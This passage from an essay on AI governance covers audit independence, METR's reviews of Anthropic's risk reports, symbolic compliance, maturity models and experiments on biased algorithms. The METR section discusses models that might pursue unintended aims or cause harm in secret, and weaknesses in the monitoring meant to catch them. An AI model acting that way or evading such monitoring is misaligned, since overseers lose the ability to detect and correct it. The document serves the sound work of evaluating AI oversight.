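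For now, lawsuits may put more pressure on these companies than the accord does. OpenAI faces a class action over the hack, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The lawyers who write such warnings have a good reason to ask the safety staff what could go wrong.

### What the accord doesn't say about auditors

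The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors.

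An audit firm might help a developer design its safety controls and then judge whether they work. It could also agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its public chatbot but never look at the agents its own engineers use. A customer who saw only the word "audited" wouldn't know that the audit had left those agents out.

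Companies and their auditors also have to agree on how much the auditors may see. An auditor who reads only the documents a company prepared can judge whether the company's argument makes sense, but needs access to test results, logs and employees to check whether the documents are true.

New York City's rules for hiring tools are more precise about who can be an auditor. An auditor can't have helped to develop or sell the tool, can't work for the company that makes or uses it, and can't have a significant financial interest in either. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't ensure that the audits measure the right thing.

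Desai recommends that auditors meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose business ties and have their own work independently checked. Auditors would also need the skills of model testers, who know how an AI system might hide a dangerous ability, and of accountants, who know how to find out whether a company follows its own procedures. Few firms are likely to be equally good at both.

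### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which had come out in August.

The part in question concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It argued that the models probably couldn't do much serious harm in secret, that its training and testing made severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did try something dangerous.

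In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A company expects its next model to be more capable, so if limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the same safeguards could be inadequate a year later.

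The reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They could check little for themselves because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight".

That internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression, with no way to correct it. METR could warn readers, but readers have to take its word for what the examples show.

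Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but their conclusions stayed the same.

METR got much more access for its next project, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the results on 5 November, and the terms and outcome were different:

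| | October review of misalignment | November work on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Remove anything or block publication | Remove non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited abilities | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

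METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains the disagreement about the threshold. Companies set thresholds like this one to have time to prepare before the danger is serious, so an outside reviewer should make public any dispute about whether a model has crossed one.

Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and protecting the information is also in Anthropic's commercial interest. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret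 it.

More access therefore gave METR better evidence for its judgement, but the public can inspect less of that evidence and now has to rely more on trusting METR.

Both reviews covered models as they stood in mid-July, and METR published its conclusions at least three months later. That was too late to affect decisions about those models, though the conclusions might influence how Anthropic handles its next one.

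### How independent an invited reviewer can be

Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access" in October. Six of them now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

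Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside.

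Gyges wrote this in September, before the reviews came out. METR later called Anthropic's case "far from adequate", so the social ties don't seem to have kept it from criticising the company. But friendship can also affect judgement in less visible ways, such as which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and one or two critical reports can't rule that out.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes their conclusions, but METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and what it may see has changed from one project to the next. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted report and other materials in March 2026, more than the October reviewers had.

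Deng and colleagues argue more broadly that when a company funds or commissions its evaluators, their work isn't truly independent, because the company has chosen the assessment and controls its terms. Much of this applies even when the company pays nothing. A law could reduce the problem by guaranteeing access and letting someone other than the company choose the reviewer.

Independence wouldn't be enough by itself, though. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. An inspector with full legal powers but little understanding of AI could miss what METR found.

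### Symbolic compliance in employment and privacy law

Lauren Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, which means satisfying a rule only on paper, begins with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but didn't specify how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures.

Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other companies as good practice, and the measures spread. Judges came to accept them too, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. A worker who sued could lose partly because the company had a complaints procedure, even if the procedure had never helped anyone.

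Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. Companies appointed privacy officers, trained employees and completed privacy assessments, all of which they could present to a regulator as proof of compliance. But an engineer might still collect more data than the product needed, because the assessment covered only whether the company had told users about it.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier interviewed leading chief privacy officers in the United States and found that pressure from regulators had given these officers real influence in their companies. Waldman later interviewed engineers and others who designed products, but found that little of this influence had reached their work. Both findings could be accurate, since the researchers spoke to people in different jobs.

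The conditions Edelman described are present in AI. The rules are often vague, companies have to interpret them, and courts or regulators will later need a way to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A hiring company could show a judge its impact assessment, its certificate and a bias audit with a perfect score, none of which would reveal the 24 qualified women.

### When formal duties help anyway

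Even so, the person a company hires for a post created for appearances may take the job seriously. A compulsory assessment gives engineers a routine occasion to raise problems, and a safety team can report problems to a board committee. Advocates can use all of these, whatever the company's reasons for creating them.

Employment law also offers some evidence for this view. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002. Those that made particular people responsible for equal opportunity, such as a committee or a full-time employee, had the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training did much less. Employers chose these measures themselves, so differences in their commitment may explain some of the results, and managing diversity isn't the same as testing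 software. But the study suggests that it matters which formal structure a law encourages.

Deng and colleagues want regulators to make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified. That would be harder to satisfy with a template. An outsider or an employee could also look for signs that a company's formal measures are affecting its products:

| What to look for | Suggests symbolic compliance | Suggests real change |
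|---|---|---|
| Timing of the assessment | The team writes it after finishing the product | The team writes it while it can still change what the filter predicts |
| Response to a bad result | A note in a file | A task with an owner, a deadline and a second test |
| Scope of an audit | The company leaves out the hardest questions | The auditor can add questions, and the report lists what it left out |
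| Unfavourable findings | The company can keep them private | The auditor can publish them and disclose what the company removed |
| Staff and budget | They shrink once a deadline has passed | They last, and staff still have access to senior leaders |
| Effect on products | Nobody can name a change | The record shows changes, delays or cancellations, with reasons |

A company's public statements are a much poorer guide. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. Mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, while "ethics" and related words appeared in only 16 of the articles. The counts show which vocabulary OpenAI prefers, but a company could write about safety often without ever delaying a product because of it.

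Most of the signs in the table are visible only from inside a company, though the White House accord will make a few easier to see. If the six companies meet their deadline, the public may learn by the new year which auditors they have hired. The contracts would be more informative than the names, because they should specify what each auditor can examine and whether it can publish a bad result.

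## Measuring which structures make a difference

A company can publish the name of its auditor, the number of responsible AI champions it has and the number of reviews it ran, and outsiders may still not know whether its products have become any better for people. This is partly because people say a structure "works" when they mean one of four things: it exists, people use it, a product changes because of it, or fewer people are harmed.

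### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Suppose the company that makes the hiring filter appoints champions in its product groups. Each outcome needs its own measure:

| Outcome | What to measure | In the hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| The structure exists | Share of product teams with a named champion and working hours set aside | The filter's team has a champion |
| People use it | Share of releases where the champion saw the plans before the team built the model | The champion asks where the recruiters' ratings came from |
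| The product changes | Share of releases that ship with a serious fault, using the same tests for every team | In tests, the filter passes 54 of 60 qualified women instead of 36 |
| Fewer people come to harm | Number of people the product wrongs in real use, per thousand it affects | Fewer qualified women miss out on an interview |

Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in the next. A champion may have the title but no free hours, or may ask about the ratings but lose the argument. Even if the team retrains the filter, recruiters may still read only the first ten names on the list.

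The measures further down the table are also harder to collect. An employer can count champions from a staff directory, but counting the qualified people the filter rejects requires finding out which rejected applicants were qualified, perhaps by interviewing a random sample of them.

Microsoft's yearly review totals belong in the second row, as does much of what practitioners tell interviewers about their daily work. The study of equal opportunity measures at 708 American workplaces went further by tracking who held which jobs, which large employers already had to report to the federal government. Few makers of AI systems have to report similar data on the people their products turn away.

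### How a maturity model scores a company

A maturity model rates how developed an organisation's practices are, on a scale from improvised to routine. Software engineers have used such models since the 1980s. The advocate who rated 50 gaps as "crawl, walk, run" used a simple one.

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate model to 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024, giving each two scores out of 100.

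The organisational score covers governance, risk management, purchasing, monitoring, cybersecurity, leaders' support and training. Each question has five levels, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average across questions.

The operational score covers specific safeguards in AI systems, such as red teaming or bias mitigation. Executives picked the risks relevant to their company, then said how far it had implemented the safeguards for them. A safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in place and 0 otherwise, and the score is again the average.

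| Level | Score | Organisations at this level, organisational score | Organisations at this level, operational score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of organisations reached one of the top two levels for their organisational arrangements, but only about 7% did so for their safeguards. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan better than they execute, which fits practitioners' own accounts, and warn that this gap could give the public a false sense of security.

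But the two scores are marked differently, which could explain much of the gap. The survey asked about six data safeguards, such as regular data audits. On average, 46% of respondents said a safeguard was fully in place, 33% were rolling it out, 14% used it ad hoc and 6% were still assessing it. All-or-nothing marking gives these answers a score of 46. Marking them in five steps, like the organisational questions, would give about 79, which is higher than the average organisational score of about 70 implied by the paper's regression results.

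Only 29% of executives picked discrimination as a relevant risk, so safeguards against it didn't count towards the operational score of the other 71%. A company could sell a biased hiring filter, fail to recognise bias as a risk and still get the top score.

Companies that are more careful about risk may even score slightly lower. Each additional risk an executive named was associated with a small drop in the operational score, about 0.65 points, but had no clear link to the organisational score. Reuel and colleagues suggest this is because managing many risks is complex and expensive. Alternatively, executives who look harder for risks may also notice more missing safeguards.

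They also report that companies with more exposure to AI regulation scored lower on both scales, but this result may be reversed. If they numbered the answers from 1 for "already regulated" to 4 for "no" and 5 for "unsure", the average answer would be 2.34, almost exactly where their regression lines cross the average scores. The negative result would then mean that companies already under regulation scored higher. Until someone checks the numbering, this finding isn't reliable evidence against regulation.

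Reuel and colleagues scored companies on their organisational arrangements and on their safeguards. They report that no organisation reached the top level on both scales, but they don't report a test of whether companies with better arrangements also had more safeguards. Both scores rely on executives' descriptions, so even a strong link between them wouldn't show that the safeguards worked.

The survey isn't entirely reliable on which structures exist, either. The share of organisations with an AI ethics board is 45.5% in the paper's main text but 25% in a chart in its appendix. All the respondents were top executives at companies with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. The consultancy Accenture supported the study financially and helped collect the data, and four of the seven researchers work there.

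### Why Microsoft advises against a single score

Microsoft's researchers took a different approach. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, set out 24 dimensions, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". A later paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), presents the 24 dimensions as a first step towards a full maturity model. They fall into three groups:

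- **Organisational foundations**, such as leadership, policy and tools
- **Team approach**, such as how early a team starts this work and how well its specialists collaborate
- **Responsible AI practice**, such as finding, measuring and reducing risks

Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise companies not to calculate an overall score, because some dimensions matter more than others. A company with level 5 tools and level 1 leadership would average 3, the same as a company at level 3 for both. Employees at the first company may have excellent fairness software but no time to use it.

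They also want leaders and product teams to rate the same dimensions and treat any disagreement as a sign that something needs work. This is better than asking only executives, because the director who had never noticed an ethical problem might have given his company a 5, while its fairness team might have given it a 2.

The model comes from interviews and focus groups in which 90 specialists and practitioners described practices they considered more or less mature. Its levels therefore reflect experienced people's views of good work. Nobody has shown that a company at level 4 harms fewer people than one at level 2, though these views may well be right. Vorvoreanu and colleagues also say that good practice in teams depends on organisational foundations. Researchers could start to test that claim with the 1,000 pairs of scores from Reuel and colleagues' survey.

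*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire meant to make scores easier to check. It is based on the NIST framework and has 60 statements about specific actions. For example, a company rates itself on whether it regularly evaluates and documents bias, rather than on whether its AI is fair. The form has a column for evidence, so an outsider could ask to see the documents.

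They also object to models that expect every company to develop in the same order. Some models put written policy before practice, which suits large corporations. One startup worried that it would lose marks for having no company-wide policy even though it was already doing the work.

Specific questions can produce much less flattering answers. Dotan and colleagues cite research on large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public contributions to the debate. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents. In Reuel and colleagues' survey two years later, at least 43% of the executives who answered said their company had a full process for documenting datasets. Companies may have improved, but the two studies also had different respondents and questions. Lu and colleagues point out that the result of a maturity assessment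 depends on its dimensions and rating method.

### What experiments have tested

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide who gets the training, tool or incentive, usually at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike. Only two of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran such an experiment. The test of Farsight is probably one of them, because the review includes that paper. Both that test and the 2025 test of sticky stories measured how many harms people could list, not whether a product became safer.

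An older experiment did examine the product. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths ability from the personal details on a job application. Each engineer then applied it to 20,000 people. The researchers knew these people's real test scores, so they could measure the errors directly. They could also alter only a person's sex to see whether the prediction changed.

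They assigned the engineers to four groups at random:

| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A sample that left some kinds of people out | None | The baseline |
| Better data | A sample without this problem | None | Less bias |
| Reminder | Same as control | A short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because predictions were less erratic |
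| Guidance | Same as control | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the sample | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it |

The reminder mostly made the algorithms' errors less erratic. It did less to reduce bias, the tendency to err consistently in the same direction. A company that checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and might wrongly conclude that its algorithms had become fairer.

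The guidance result shows that counting structures can mislead. Of the three groups with flawed data, the guidance group was given the most support. But its algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder, because the engineers who didn't follow the advice lowered the group's results. A maturity model that gave points for written guidance would have wrongly ranked the guidance group above the reminder group.

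Cowgill and colleagues also randomly varied the engineers' performance incentives. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to the incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit. A bonus for fairness might therefore achieve little in a team that can't afford to fix its data.

"Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?" found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But two men's algorithms tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging the predictions of a man's algorithm and a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. This supports mixed teams because their members' mistakes overlap less, not because some engineers are less prejudiced.

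About 80% of the engineers were at a machine-learning bootcamp and did the task as graded homework. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers. None of the participants had a product manager pressing for a launch, and no employer used the algorithms to reject anyone. The flaw in the data was also easier to repair than the hiring filter's biased ratings, because the test scores were correct but covered too narrow a group.

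The experiment is still good evidence that data, incentives and advice can change what engineers build, and that advice can fail. It didn't test champions, central teams or review boards.

### Why comparisons between companies mislead

It is much easier to compare companies that have a structure with companies that don't. Suppose a survey finds that companies with champions release fewer faulty products. There are at least three reasons to doubt that the champions caused the difference.

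Well-funded companies tend to adopt many structures at once. A company with champions may also have a central team, more testers and enough money to postpone a launch. If its products are better, any of these could be the cause. Adjusting for company size would help only a little, because companies of the same size can have very different attitudes to risk.

Incident counts may make careful companies look worse. Suppose one company releases products with 40 serious faults and finds 32 of them, while another releases products with 60 and finds only 18. The second company's incident log will look better, although its products have more faults and it has missed 42 of them. A new champion could make a team look worse in the same way, by finding problems that nobody used to record.

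Finally, people rate themselves and their employers generously. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group sorted organisations into four stages and put 52% in the top two, but its chief ethics officer, Steven Mills, said that many were "overly optimistic" about their progress, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. Surveys are even weaker evidence when the same person describes both the structure and its results, as in the 2026 survey of product managers. A loyal employee may exaggerate both, which makes them look linked even if they aren't.

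Following one company over time avoids some of these problems but adds others. If faults fall in the year after champions arrive, the cause might be a better language model or a new law. The company needs to compare teams that have champions with similar teams that had none during the same year.

### An invented test of champions

Suppose a large company wants to know whether champions reduce serious faults. It picks half of its product teams at random to get champions now, and the rest get them a year later. Assessors who don't know which teams have champions run the same tests on every release and record whether it shipped with a serious unresolved fault, such as a hiring filter that rejects far more qualified women than qualified men. Because every team faces the same tests, a champion can't make a team look worse by searching harder for faults.

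Say that 30% of releases have such a fault without champions, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. The number of releases it needs in each group, *n*, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of faulty releases without champions (0.30) and p₂ is the share with them (0.20). The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level: if champions make no difference, the test will wrongly report one about 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets 80% power: if champions really do cut faults from 30% to 20%, the test will detect it about 80% of the time. With these numbers:

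n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

The company therefore needs about 290 releases with champions and 290 without. This assumes that every release is unrelated to the others, which is unrealistic. A team that ships one faulty product is likelier to ship another, because the same people are working with the same data and deadlines. To allow for this, the company multiplies the answer by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

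In this formula, *m* is the number of releases from each team and *r* measures how alike a team's releases are, from 0 (no more alike than releases from different teams) to 1 (all faulty or all sound). With ten releases per team and an *r* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the company needs about 550 releases in each group.

The size of the effect matters even more:

| Share of faulty releases falls from 30% to | Releases per group if all are unrelated | Releases per group with ten from each team | Teams per group |
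|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1,250 | about 2,370 | about 237 |
| 20% | about 290 | about 550 | about 55 |
| 15% | about 120 | about 220 | about 22 |
| 10% | about 60 | about 110 | about 11 |

A company with 110 product teams that each ship ten times a year could detect the fall to 20% in about a year. Microsoft, Google and a few others are probably large enough. Such a company can rarely appoint and train every champion at once, so it would lose little by choosing at random which teams go first, instead of starting with the enthusiasts.

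Smaller companies can't make up for having few teams by running the test longer. With an *r* of 0.1, even a team that ships hundreds of releases gives no more information than ten unrelated releases, so a company would need at least 29 teams in each group however long the test lasted. A startup with one team has no comparison group, and at one release a month it would take 48 years to reach 580 releases.

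A small test can also do damage if people misread it. With 100 unrelated releases in each group, the company would have only about a 38% chance of detecting a real fall from 30% to 20%. An executive could mistake an unclear result for evidence that champions don't work, and cut their hours.

Startups could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as a serious fault and were willing to show each other their failures. They could also test smaller changes by assigning individual engineers to different conditions, as Cowgill and colleagues did with useful results. This requires far fewer products than testing whole teams.

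Even large companies have too few releases to measure changes in rare harms. To detect a fall in the share of releases that cause harm from 1% to 0.5%, a company would need about 4,700 unrelated releases in each group. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in its latest year, so the test would take almost four years even if each counted as a separate release. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a frontier developer has no rate to compare. It could instead plant known faults in the material its reviewers receive, then count how many they catch and how often the launch goes ahead anyway.
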